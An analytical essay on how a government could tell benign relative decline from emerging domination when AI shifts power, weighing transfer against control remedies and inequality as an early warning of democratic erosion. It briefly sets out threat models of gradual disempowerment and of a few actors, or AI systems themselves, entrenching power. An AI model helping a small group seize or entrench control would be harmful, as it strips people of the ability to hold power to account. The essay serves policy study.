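# Choosing remedies for AI-driven power shifts when inequality may be mistaken for domination

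## Relative decline, domination and the remedies for each

An AI-driven power shift is a change, caused by artificial intelligence, in who can get what they want done, including when others resist. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) adapts this wording from the sociologist Max Weber. Such a shift could leave most people with a smaller share of wealth and influence but still comfortable, safe and able to remove a bad government. It could also be the early stage of something much worse, in which a handful of people gain power over everyone else and answer to nobody. The first is mainly a problem of incomes, while the second is a problem of who controls the AI. The two look much alike in their early years, so a government may have to choose a remedy before it knows which one it faces.

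### How AI could shift power

*Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes several ways AI could move power from many people to a few. The simplest is by replacing workers. If AI systems do a job more cheaply than people, wages fall or jobs disappear, and the money goes to whoever owns the systems and the data centres that run them.

AI could also let small groups do what once took many cooperating people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Leaders of efforts that large have to convince many people that the work is good, or at least tolerable, because staff can quit, leak or refuse. An AI workforce that does whatever its owner directs removes that check.

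Once AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems, each generation speeds up the next, and the first developer with such systems may pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

80,000 Hours also lists forces that could work against these outcomes: laggards might catch up, competition might keep giving ordinary customers smarter models, and AI could support direct democracy by making people's preferences easier to combine.

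### Why institutions might stop serving people

A fall in wages is distinct from a loss of political power, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that one leads to the other. It starts from the claim that governments, markets and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the institutions depend on people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is a large part of why institutions serve people, though hardly anyone notices it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

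A state needs taxpayers, so it has a reason to keep them productive. It needs soldiers and police, as even a dictator does, and they come from the population and can refuse orders. It also needs officials to apply the law, and they have discretion. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly, whom the paper cites, held that this reliance pushed states to become more responsive, since a state that wants skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that wants a willing army has a reason to extend political rights.

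Suppose AI does most of the work. Taxes on AI profits fund the state, autonomous weapons and automated surveillance replace soldiers and police, and software runs government offices. Each change weakens a practical reason for the state to treat its people well. People can still deliberately try to steer events, but a strike has little force when the employer can replace the workers at once. People's loss of influence also spreads from one domain to another, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. This can happen without anyone planning it, as each firm and ministry cuts people out because its rivals are doing so.

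Much of the paper is about power that passes to AI systems themselves. The mechanism applies equally when a few people direct those systems, and that case is the relevant one when choosing between remedies for a power shift among people.

The argument's main real-world support is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that a government with oil money can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws the same parallel and adds that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, which is a rich country and is more useful as an example of how a rentier state can keep its citizens in comfort and still give them no say. Norway,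 however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The rentier cases therefore make it plausible that accountability weakens when a state stops needing its people, but they do not show that an established democracy will lose accountability.

### Benign relative decline

A group can lose influence without coming to much harm. Matthew Barnett gave the aristocracy as the main example in a comment on 30 January 2025 under Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which announced the paper. Barnett wrote that aristocrats lost influence because of the industrial revolution, yet most people do not regard this as bad. The economy was growing, so individual aristocrats did not have to become worse off as their class declined, and non-aristocrats mostly gained.

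"Benign relative decline" means that a group's share of wealth or influence falls while its members stay secure, keep their rights and can still hold the powerful to account.

The British record supports Barnett fairly well. According to a Macmillan history textbook, a few thousand families owned more than half of Britain's cultivated land in the mid-nineteenth century, and individual landowners suffered little materially from industrialisation even as their class gave way to businessmen. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), a study of the estates that hereditary peers left at death, found no fall in their average wealth during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century, either in absolute terms or relative to others. Their wealth began to decline seriously only with the Second World War. The same study attributes much of their loss of political influence to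 the growth of new parties and to curbs on the House of Lords. Wealth and influence can therefore change at quite different times, and a person's wealth is a poor guide to how much influence they still have.

Britain was a gentle case, though. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Millidge (2025) uses the same history as a warning. Aristocrats entered the industrial revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, but they lost their dominance within one or two centuries because the new fortunes came from factories and railways rather than from land. Some readers pointed out in reply that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others cited the French royals and the Qing dynasty, whose decline was not benign.

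A bigger difficulty with applying the example to AI is that the rising group may be the owners of AI rather than the AIs themselves. Barnett meant that humans might decline peacefully while AIs rise. The aristocracy was a small group that lost power to a much larger one, whereas an AI-driven shift of the kind at issue here would take power from nearly everybody and give it to a few. The example therefore shows that relative decline can be benign, but not whether this one would be.

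Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked Barnett what would protect people who had nothing left that the stronger party needed. Barnett replied that the law would. He argued that any individual is already hopelessly weak against the rest of society combined, yet lives without fear because courts and police protect life and property, and that retirees do no work but live well on what they own. Turner doubted that such laws could bind a much more powerful party. Their exchange was about superintelligent AI, but relative decline among people is also benign only as long as the law still binds those gaining power.

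### Domination and extreme power concentration

Domination is the condition in which the law, or anything else, no longer does so. The term comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy (no relation to the American party) that understands freedom as having no master. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, which applies the idea to AI companies, takes its definition from a 1996 article by the philosopher Philip Pettit. One party dominates another to the extent that:

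1. it has the capacity to interfere with the other,
2. it can do so at will and with impunity, and
3. the interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

"Interfere" here means to make a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's options, so a passenger who happens to take another's favourite seat on the train has not interfered. "At will" means that the stronger party needs nobody's agreement, and "with impunity" means that it faces no penalty afterwards.

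Domination requires only the capacity to interfere, so it can exist even when no one interferes. Hamilton retells Pettit's standard example of a slave whose kindly master never gives an order. The master could still step in at any moment, so the slave will probably adjust his behaviour to suit him. A wife who showers a bad-tempered husband with praise to keep him calm is in a similar position.

Wide discretion alone does not amount to domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to which Congress has delegated a great deal of discretion. The entry holds that this makes nobody less free as long as the bank has to answer for how it pursues publicly known goals and keeps to the means the law allows. Domination also comes in degrees, which matters for a power shift that may take years.

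Stead and Hobbs describe where such a process could end. Their "extreme AI-driven power concentration" has three components:

- AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, for example through sole access to the best models or chips.
- That actor uses the power to disempower a majority of people. The means might be political (a coup, mass surveillance), economic, military, or a matter of controlling what people know.
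- The arrangement becomes so firmly fixed that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A ruler with loyal AI systems, for instance, no longer needs the generals and officials who could once have removed him.

Pettit's definition and this one come apart in the middle. Stead and Hobbs require that the powerful actually use what they have. For Pettit, the ability to use it is already domination. A company that could switch off a country's hospitals without consequences, and never does, dominates that country on Pettit's account but does not meet the second component of extreme concentration. (Whether great wealth amounts to domination all by itself is a further dispute among philosophers.)

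"Emerging concentration" is a power shift that is on its way to domination but that people could still reverse without great difficulty. "Entrenchment" is the stage at which those who hold power can block any attempt to contest or reverse the shift. Emerging concentration is worth catching because, after entrenchment, the people who would want a remedy can no longer choose one.

### Transfer remedies and control remedies

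A transfer remedy, such as a cash payment, moves income or goods to those who have lost out but doesn't change who controls AI. A control remedy, such as a break-up, a veto or an enforceable audit, changes who can direct AI systems or the firms and agencies that own them.

Transfers suit benign relative decline, where the courts and elections still work and people simply have a smaller share of the total, so money repairs most of the damage. Control remedies suit emerging concentration because the problem there is power, as it is with the kindly master. Republicans, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, want to curb either the master's arbitrary power or his subjects' dependence on him, rather than make him a better person. A monthly payment does nothing about the master's power and may increase the dependence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when a government becomes the main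 distributor of AI-generated wealth, it gains economic leverage over its citizens just as they lose theirs over it.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges legislatures to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, before governments lose their incentive to look after people. If the revenue goes to displaced workers, the tax is a transfer remedy justified by a control problem. Firms would go on directing their systems as before, and the state would draw more of its income from AI, which is the dependence the paper warns about.

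The two kinds of remedy overlap. People depend less on the powerful if they hold an income by right and nobody can withdraw it, and Hamilton notes that theorists have defended basic income on republican grounds. Control remedies also carry a risk, because somebody has to exercise the control. Pettit, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), calls the state a two-edged sword because, without limits on what it may do, it can become a worse threat to freedom than the private power it was supposed to restrain.

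A government can therefore make two mistakes. It can raise a false alarm, mistaking benign relative decline for emerging concentration and breaking up firms that were under good control. It can also miss a case of emerging concentration, treating it as benign relative decline and sending out cheques while the ability to stop the concentration diminishes. The two mistakes may not be equally harmful.

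### An imagined country

An invented country serves as the example throughout. Three firms there supply nearly all AI labour, meaning the work that AI systems do in place of people. Workers' share of national income has fallen from 60% to 35% in eight years. Median income rises 3% a year after inflation, and the country still holds elections.

The three firms in the imagined country exaggerate a real concentration. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. The imagined firms might compete hard for customers, obey the courts and lose business when they behave badly. Or they might be able to cut off a ministry or a newspaper whenever they liked, with no rival willing to step in. Both situations are possible with three firms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentration alone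 does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that its effects depend on accountability, contestable decisions and institutional constraints.

Labour's share of income in the imagined country falls about sixteen times as fast as it did in the United States, where it went from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* records a further drop in the next quarter. But a falling share doesn't show whether workers face relative decline or domination. If most households own shares or have pension funds that do, they may have swapped wages for dividends and kept their independence. If they own nothing, they have lost the power to strike and got nothing in return. Nor does a falling share show that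 AI is the cause. The American decline began decades before modern AI, and Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, cites the economist Gregory Daco's view that the country's surprising productivity gains so far also predate AI.

Rising median income looks like the reassuring fact on the list, since eight years of 3% growth leave the person in the middle 27% better off. If the population is constant and median income moves in line with total wages, total wages have also risen 27%. But labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 35%, so the whole economy must be 1.27 × 60/35, or about 2.2 times, its former size, which means it has grown roughly 10% a year. Income from everything other than labour is about three and a half times its former level. People are better off but much further behind, which is just what benign relative decline would look like.

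It is also what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", in which people keep considerable wealth but gradually lose influence, and prosperity hides the loss. Despite the similar name, this differs from benign relative decline because citizens also lose their hold on the state. If the economy has grown more slowly than 10% a year, wages cannot explain the rise in median income. Something else must make up the difference, perhaps dividends from shares that people own outright or payments that a minister could stop next month, and the income figure does not show which.

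If voters can still elect a government that taxes the three firms, regulates them or breaks them up, the country has its most important safeguard. But Kulveit and colleagues expect that democratic processes could persist in form and mean less, as officials come to rely on AI systems to draft, apply and explain laws. 80,000 Hours adds that very fast progress could make election cycles too slow to matter much, and that lobbying and misinformation could distort the vote. So even if elections are held on time and the losers leave office, this does not show that the winners can make any of the three firms do something it does not want to do.

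## Whether great inequality is already domination

Some egalitarians would deny that benign relative decline differs from emerging concentration, in which case a government could not mistake one for the other. If being much richer than other people is already a kind of power over them, then citizens who keep falling further behind the owners of AI are already under those owners' power, even if they live comfortably and their elections are fair. Lovett argues for this view in *Wealth, Power, and Equality* (2025), although he usually calls the condition subordination rather than domination.

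### Wealth as power over people

Lovett argues that wealth gives its owner power over other people, because he can pay them to do what he wants. He also argues that unequal power of this kind makes a relationship objectionable in the same way as the one between king and subject, though less severely. He concludes that a gap in wealth is objectionable in itself. Because someone with slightly more money than a neighbour also has slightly more power over that neighbour, only equal wealth would remove the objection completely. Lovett accepts this and recommends confiscatory wealth taxes and large transfers.

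The argument concerns pairs of people rather than classes. Jeff Bezos could pay almost anyone to be his personal assistant, and almost nobody could pay him to be theirs. He has this power even if he never seeks political influence. Lovett treats buying political influence as a separate and more tractable problem, and points out that money buys much less of it in Sweden than in the United States. The power to hire people would survive any reform that stopped money from buying political influence, since being able to pay for things is part of what it means to have money.

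The ability to help someone can be a way of dominating them. One objection is that an offer of money only adds to a person's options, so it can't be power over them. Pettit's definition of domination supports this objection, because it counts only interference that makes someone's options worse. Lovett answers with the case of a doctor who has made the only cure for a patient's rare and fatal illness, and who will supply it if the patient becomes his servant. A refusal would leave the patient no worse off than if the doctor had never existed, yet the doctor clearly has the patient in his power.

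That seems right, and it matters for AI, because whoever hands out money to people with no other income is in much the same position as the doctor. But if a second doctor sold the same cure at an ordinary price, the first might be just as rich and yet could no longer make anyone his servant. His power came from the patient's need and the lack of another supplier. Bezos's money gives him a similar hold only over someone who has nothing else to live on. So the case shows that the power to benefit people can dominate them, but not that greater wealth always does.

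Lovett has a way to resist this. On one account of power he considers, having power over people just means being able to affect what they do. An employer who offers a well-paid engineer a higher salary and so hires her away from a rival has power over her in that sense, but it is a further question whether anything is wrong with that.

### When unequal power is objectionable

Many unequal relationships look harmless. Parents closely control their children's lives, for example, but Lovett argues that children have a weaker claim not to be under someone else's power because they can't yet reason well. Having less money than Bezos does not weaken an adult's claim in the same way.

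When teachers direct students or doctors direct patients, Lovett says, the weaker party has waived the claim, much as a boxer who steps into the ring agrees to be punched. A waiver counts only if the person gives it voluntarily, has decent alternatives and can take it back. Someone who had other good options and chose to work for Bezos may have waived the claim against him as an employer, but the rest of the population was never asked to accept his fortune.

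Lovett's conditions for a waiver matter a lot here. A student can drop the course, a patient can see another doctor, and either can complain to someone with the authority to punish misconduct. Without those protections the relationship starts to look bad, even if the student signed up gladly. Being able to leave or complain may do more than the original consent to make teaching harmless.

Another possible excuse for unequal power is that it benefits the people under it. Lovett rejects this with the case of a benevolent and competent dictator, who makes better policy than the voters would and may even protect their rights better, but still holds them subject to his power. Republicans agree entirely, since the dictator is in the same position as the kindly master. The case is a good answer to anyone who excuses AI fortunes because median income is rising 3% a year. But it can't settle the dispute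 between Lovett and the republicans, because a dictator faces no checks at all, while a rich citizen normally faces several.

Elected representatives are a better test. They make laws that bind everyone else, so Lovett has to explain why it is tolerable for them to have far more power than others. He says that voters remove representatives who use their power harmfully, and that people have less power over others when they would face serious consequences for using it. He applies the same reasoning to a physically stronger neighbour, whose strength gives him little power over others in a well-policed society because he would be arrested for pushing them around.

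But the neighbour is still just as strong. If the police can make strength fairly harmless without making everyone equally strong, the law might make money fairly harmless without making everyone equally rich. Lovett notes that labour law restricts what the rich can do with their money only in some ways, and that a complete ban on paying for services would amount to expropriation. Republicans can do without such a ban if people are able to turn down an offer and employers who abuse their position suffer for it.

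Lovett would still object to the remaining power, the ability to make tempting offers. He imagines a speaker so gifted that he can talk a listener into anything, and finds the relationship unsettling. He concludes that unequal powers of persuasion are objectionable too, though the inequality is usually too small to matter much. Readers who see nothing wrong with having a more eloquent friend may therefore doubt the premise.

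### The republican reply and its limits

Republicans judge domination by whether the weaker party has what Pettit calls "antipower", which Hamilton explains as reciprocal power over the people and institutions that govern one's life. Power does not dominate people if the law can punish it and they can escape it by going elsewhere. Equal wealth is neither necessary nor sufficient for preventing domination. Two equally rich landowners would dominate one another if each could burn down the other's house without penalty, while a billionaire who owns a shop does not dominate a shopper who can sue it or use a different one.

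This reply distinguishes benign relative decline from domination, but it depends heavily on people having real alternatives. Critics of republicanism have argued that if the ability to interfere is enough for domination, ordinary markets leave nearly everyone dominated. That is an overstatement for a market with many employers, where losing any one job is a nuisance. The argument is much more convincing where there are few firms, as in the imagined country if no rival would serve a customer that one of the three firms had cut off.

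AI could also take away the alternative most people rely on, which is selling their work to someone else. A person who can't earn a wage anywhere is closer to the patient than to the engineer. So Lovett's conclusion could become roughly true in an economy where few people can earn a living, even though his argument doesn't establish it for today's economy.

### Whether automation makes inequality run away

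Great wealth might lead to domination even if it is not itself domination. Discussions of this causal claim usually start with the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think his argument was wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

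Trammell and Patel's reasoning depends on whether machines need workers. Hammers are less useful when there are not enough hands to hold them, so as the rich accumulate capital (machines, buildings and everything else productive apart from labour), each extra unit earns less and wages rise. This has kept the accumulation in check. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. Robots would then stay useful however many there were, and the share of income going to their owners would approach 100%.

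Income would then be distributed roughly as capital is, which is very unequally. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American coefficient at 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The poorest half of households own 1% of those shares. The highest national income coefficient on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Houses, which make up about half the wealth of poorer Americans, would gain little from automation. The best investments may also be closed to small savers, since private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

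Trammell and Patel argue that once this has happened, a steep global tax on capital will be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The tax has to be global because robot factories could go anywhere. If capital earned 100% a year and its owners sent all their new investment to the country with lower taxes, that country would have twice as much capital as its rival within a year.

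All this is about who has the money, and they say much less about power. They respond to the argument that democracy would fade once the economy no longer needed workers by saying that power may come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production. AI could spread that ability widely, for instance by making it easier to engineer a virus. They think that a society with some imagination could keep enough of this power in many hands for people to demand a say.

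In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit replied that a virus threatens people far more than it threatens a state run by machines. He added that if the threat did work, a large population would be a danger that the state had every reason to reduce. Both points seem strong. A population whose political standing depends on its ability to start an epidemic is not secure in any ordinary sense, and the people in charge would have a strong excuse to watch it closely.

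### The economists' objections

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise to perhaps 70% or 80%, but doubts that it will reach 100%. For that to happen, either people would have to be no better than machines at anything, even relatively, or capital would have to grow forever. Capital keeps growing only while it earns enough to cover its loss of value and persuade people to save. Fast progress makes machines better at replacing workers, but it also makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, new capital has to earn more than 33% a year for growth to continue, however much capital already exists.

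Restrepo (2025) reaches the opposite result in a model where computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero, yet wages do not. They settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. This result depends on computing power continuing to grow, which Albrecht questions, so the two disagree mainly about how long investors will find it worthwhile to build more.

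Albrecht's other objection matters more to a government choosing a remedy, because it applies while people still earn wages. If savers require a certain return after tax, a tax on capital leads them to invest less until the return before tax rises enough to offset the tax. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall.

This effect could be large in the imagined country, where capital takes 65% of national income. Suppose the government taxes income from capital at 10% and savers insist on the same return after tax. The return before tax must then rise by a ninth, and on standard assumptions wages eventually fall by roughly a sixth. Giving workers all the revenue wouldn't quite make up for this, because there would be less capital to tax. A global tax wouldn't solve the problem either, since people could still save less.

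The result depends on owners earning no more than it takes to make them save. If much of the three firms' income is monopoly profit, the government can tax a good part of it without discouraging investment, because the firms would still earn more than they need to keep investing. So whether a tax on AI wealth helps workers depends partly on its owners' market power, which cannot be inferred from labour's share of income.

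In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises both sides. He agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but lists several premises they leave unstated: people go on owning the capital, property rights hold at any scale, and some government can still collect taxes. He also asks why Albrecht is measuring how easily capital replaces labour in a world where it has already done so. That complaint is fair for the far future but weaker for the years before it, when a government would be choosing a remedy, and Albrecht is mainly writing about those earlier years.

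Mowshowitz expects AIs to end up with the capital in such a world, but two of his points also apply to a power shift among people. He sees nothing wrong with inequality as such, and wouldn't mind other people owning galaxies if everyone could live in peace on $10 million a year, but he worries that enough wealth soon becomes power. He also thinks redistribution depends on who is in charge when the time comes. He expects a great deal of it if voters keep control, but considers any payment they receive after losing control to be charity.

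Kulveit (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* and names Trammell's essay as an example. Economists usually take property rights as given, he writes, but owning something often just means having a row in a database run by a state or a company. The row has value only while the state can and will enforce it. Capital therefore gives its owners lasting power only if they control the state or the state protects them. Whether it would protect small owners as well as large ones is a political question that we can't answer with a model of income shares.

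### Whether shares and taxes would keep people secure

Kulveit had already debated this with Tom Davidson. Davidson's rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), respond to a paper on gradual disempowerment that Kulveit co-wrote. Davidson was not convinced that people would lose economic power when they lost their wages, because they would still own capital and very capable AI could invest it for them. If AIs earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs. If it didn't, governments could tax the wages at more than half.

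Kulveit answered that it is hard to own a slice of everything while the economy is being transformed, because much of the new wealth is in new firms. Shares and taxes also depend on the state, so people would have to rely on it more than they do now. And income collected in people's name need not be under their control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its thirteenth-century forerunners did collect money for the king to use, but today the king has practically no say over the revenue.

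Davidson replied that AI advisers could pick investments as venture capitalists do, so people wouldn't be limited to funds that track the market. He also asked why the state would matter more than it does today, when all property already depends on it. I think the best point in the exchange came from someone answering on Kulveit's behalf, who said that a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

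 It explains why swapping wages for dividends can leave people less secure even when the amount is the same.

One commenter doubted the comparison with kings because British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to others. So the British case shows that a formal title can outlast the power behind it, but not that people would fail to notice the loss of power.

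The two men were also answering somewhat different questions. Davidson argued that people as a whole would keep control of wealth, but he grants that only a small fraction of them might own it and that economic power would become very concentrated. Even if he is right, most people could still end up dominated by the few who own the capital.

He does sketch a way to include the rest, in which the state would use taxes on AI to give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have incomes that didn't depend on the government deciding each year to redistribute. A later government could still seize the investments, but it would have to take property from millions of people, which is more conspicuous than letting a benefit lapse. This gives people some protection, but only as long as they can punish a government for taking their property.

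### What each view implies for remedies

If Lovett is right, any AI-driven power shift that widens the gap in wealth puts people further under the power of the rich, so a government cannot be mistaken in treating it as a problem of power. It can still choose a bad remedy. Breaking up the three firms would do little by Lovett's standard if the same shareholders owned all the pieces. Destroying some of the shareholders' wealth would do more, even if nobody else became richer, and Lovett accepts this consequence of his view.

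His view also makes transfer remedies harder to separate from control remedies, because he measures wealth by the resources a person can actually control. Equal dividends would therefore not make people equal if a few executives or ministers still decided what the AI systems did.

On the republican view, great inequality can be mistaken for domination, because a person can have an enormous fortune while the law still constrains them and others still have alternatives to dealing with them. The size of the gap matters less than whether people can refuse the rich and penalise them for abuse, so a secure income could reduce domination even if the gap stayed as wide.

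If wealth turns into domination over time, the diagnosis should cover how. Most contributors to *Wealth and Power* (2023), a collection edited by Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen, write about private wealth capturing government, for example through lobbying. The investor Paul Graham, whom Mowshowitz quotes, mentions tilting elections, bribing officials for pardons and buying up the news media. AI would add automated armies and dependence on state payments. Two countries with the same Gini coefficient could differ on all of these, and only one might need a control remedy.

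The type of transfer matters too. Trammell and Patel note that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would be efficient in the simplest version of their model. But where large investors earn higher returns, ownership would still end up completely concentrated, and people could live well on the payments while owning nothing. They argue that a government has to redistribute capital itself to spread power as well as income.

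Lovett is fairly confident that a country can cut the link between wealth and political influence, and Sweden is some evidence for this. But Sweden still depends on its people, and Kulveit warned in his comment on Trammell and Patel's essay that this dependence would fall at roughly the same time as labour's share of income. If so, a ban on political donations would close one channel of influence while others opened. A tax on capital would also require a government that the owners of capital could not yet overrule, so their power over the government is the channel to examine first.

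## How reliably the two can be told apart in time

A government needs to diagnose a power shift early, before the people gaining power can block a remedy. Nobody knows how accurate an early diagnosis would be, because there is no collection of past AI-driven power shifts to check it against. The nearest substitute is democratic erosion, in which an elected president or prime minister weakens the courts, press and legislature meant to restrain him. Political scientists have studied whether economic inequality predicts erosion, and their results give a rough idea of how much a government could learn from figures on income and wealth.

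### What inequality predicts

Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, followed 92 countries from 1995 to 2020. Their data contain 1,922 observations, each covering one country in one year. They count 23 spells of democratic erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

They identify the spells with a method by the political scientist Melis Laebens, based on expert ratings from the research project Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem). Some ratings concern courts and legislatures, such as whether the government obeys the high court, and others concern voters and civil society, such as whether the government harasses journalists. Laebens looks for countries where at least one rating of each kind has fallen over the past five years. She then examines each case and drops those where the leader was not grabbing power.

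Erosion in this sense is a reasonable stand-in for emerging concentration of power, since people are losing their means of holding the powerful to account. But it covers only power that heads of government take for themselves, so a company that could shut down a ministry at will would not appear in the data.

Rau and Stokes's simplest model has one input, the Gini coefficient of income after taxes and benefits, on a scale from 0 to 100. At Sweden's level of 26.4, the predicted chance that a country's democracy is eroding in a given year is 4%. It is 8.4% at the United States' 38.4, and 31% at the level of South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. Each extra Gini point raises the odds of erosion by about 7%.

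Those differences in risk are big, but they are weak grounds for diagnosing any one country. About 9% of all the country-years fall within a spell of erosion, so the American figure is slightly below average. Inequality alone would not have marked the United States as especially at risk, yet Rau and Stokes count it among the eroding countries. Even a country as unequal as South Africa would be free of erosion in about two years out of three.

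A test based only on inequality would also miss democratic erosion in countries with fairly equal incomes. Stokes (2025), in *Investing in Democracy Means Fighting Income Inequality*, notes that Hungary was more equal than 80% of democracies in 2015, Ukraine more equal than 85% and Poland more equal than two-thirds, yet democracy eroded in all three. She suggests that rising inequality may have mattered more there than its level. But leaders can also erode democracy while inequality falls, as Evo Morales did in Bolivia and Rafael Correa did in Ecuador.

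Rau and Stokes do better with a model that uses the Gini coefficient, income per person and the year. Given a random pair of country-years, one eroding and one sound, the model gives the eroding one the higher risk four times out of five. This is easier than diagnosing a single country, because anyone comparing the pair already knows that exactly one is eroding.

Some of the model's accuracy also comes from the year. Erosion became more common over the period, so the model can rank many pairs correctly just because one observation comes from 1997 and the other from 2019. That doesn't help decide which of two countries is in trouble today. In another version, the year and a measure of how much rival parties' supporters dislike each other rank 83% of pairs correctly without any information about inequality. Adding the Gini coefficient raises this to 88%.

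### How firm the link is

Schechtl (2025), in *Rising Wealth Inequality and Democratic Backsliding across U.S. States*, calls earlier research on inequality and democratic erosion "inconclusive", partly because most of it compares very different countries and looks at income rather than wealth. He compares the fifty American states, which share a federal constitution. States where wealth inequality rose tended to see their democracy scores fall, and the link was strongest for the wealth shares of the very richest, up to the top 0.01%.

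This supports Rau and Stokes, but it also shows how a government could misuse their finding. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality, Schechtl points out that New York is one of the most unequal states and still scores fairly well on democracy. Some more equal states have slipped much further. So a government that ranked states by current inequality would raise a false alarm about New York.

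Democratic backsliding may also cause inequality. *The economic consequences of democratic backsliding* (Boese-Schlosser, Desbordes and colleagues, 2025) finds that backsliding in American states between 2000 and 2023 increased inequality. If so, a rise in inequality could be a late sign of backsliding, and a government that waited for it would lose time.

Others doubt that there is much of a link. Caeiro, Gisselquist and Puzon (2025), in *Inequality, income, and democracy in perspective*, call the existing results "mixed and inconsistent". The blog post *Does inequality undermine democracy?* reports new regressions with a clear link between countries but only tiny and inconsistent effects within a country over time. The post dismisses Rau and Stokes's result as purely correlational. That is a little harsh, because Rau and Stokes also compare each country with itself in other years, and inequality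 still predicts erosion. But they have nothing like an experiment, so the doubt about causes is reasonable.

Cause matters less for diagnosis than for choosing a remedy. An indicator can be useful without causing what it predicts, just as a falling barometer helps predict storms without causing them. But an indicator can become unreliable if conditions change, which is a real worry with AI.

Knowing where wealth comes from may help distinguish inequality from domination. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Bagchi and Fagerstrom divide billionaires in 149 countries into those who owe their fortunes to political connections and those who don't. Overall wealth inequality had only a weak relationship with democracy five years later, while politically connected wealth had a robust negative one. But the effect was small. An increase in connected wealth of 2.3%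 of national income lowered a country's democracy score by 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, even where owners could not move their capital abroad.

They use the United States as an example of high inequality with almost no connected wealth and a healthy democracy, but their data end in 2017. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, the country has since lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. A low figure for connected wealth therefore did not guarantee that democracy would stay healthy either.

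### How many alarms would be true

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 country-years are eroding, which is close to the proportion in Rau and Stokes's data, and that a test correctly classifies 72% of the eroding country-years and 72% of the sound ones. This accuracy is roughly equivalent to ranking four pairs in five correctly, if the risk scores in both groups form bell curves of the same width and the cut-off lies halfway between them.

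| | Eroding | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 72 | 252 | 324 |
| No alarm | 28 | 648 | 676 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 72 of the 324 alarms are true, or about 22%, even though the test is right 72% of the time. There are nine times as many sound country-years as eroding ones, so false alarms outnumber true ones. The test is still informative for a government, because an alarm raises the chance of erosion from 10% to 22%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 4%.

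Moving the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. On the same assumptions, a test strict enough for half its alarms to be correct would catch only about 21 of the 100 real cases. A test lenient enough to catch 90 would also raise about 480 false alarms. Which test is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Early warning is harder still. Rau and Stokes predict whether a country's democracy is eroding in a given year, which may be the eighth year of a spell, but a government worried about emerging concentration wants to know whether a spell is starting. If all 23 spells began within the period, a sound democracy started to erode in a little over 1% of years. A test that was right 72% of the time about whether erosion was starting would raise around 30 false alarms for every true one.

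The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the dangerous condition is. If 300 of the 1,000 country-years were eroding, just over half of the same test's alarms would be correct. Nobody knows what share of AI-driven power shifts would lead to domination, so nobody can say how far to trust an alarm about one. Someone who already thinks domination is likely and someone who thinks it is rare could agree on how accurate the test is and still reasonably disagree about whether a particular alarm is correct.

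### Why AI may make the tests worse

All the countries that Rau and Stokes studied needed their workers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about how much that need restrains governments, the same Gini coefficient would be more dangerous in an economy that AI mostly runs.

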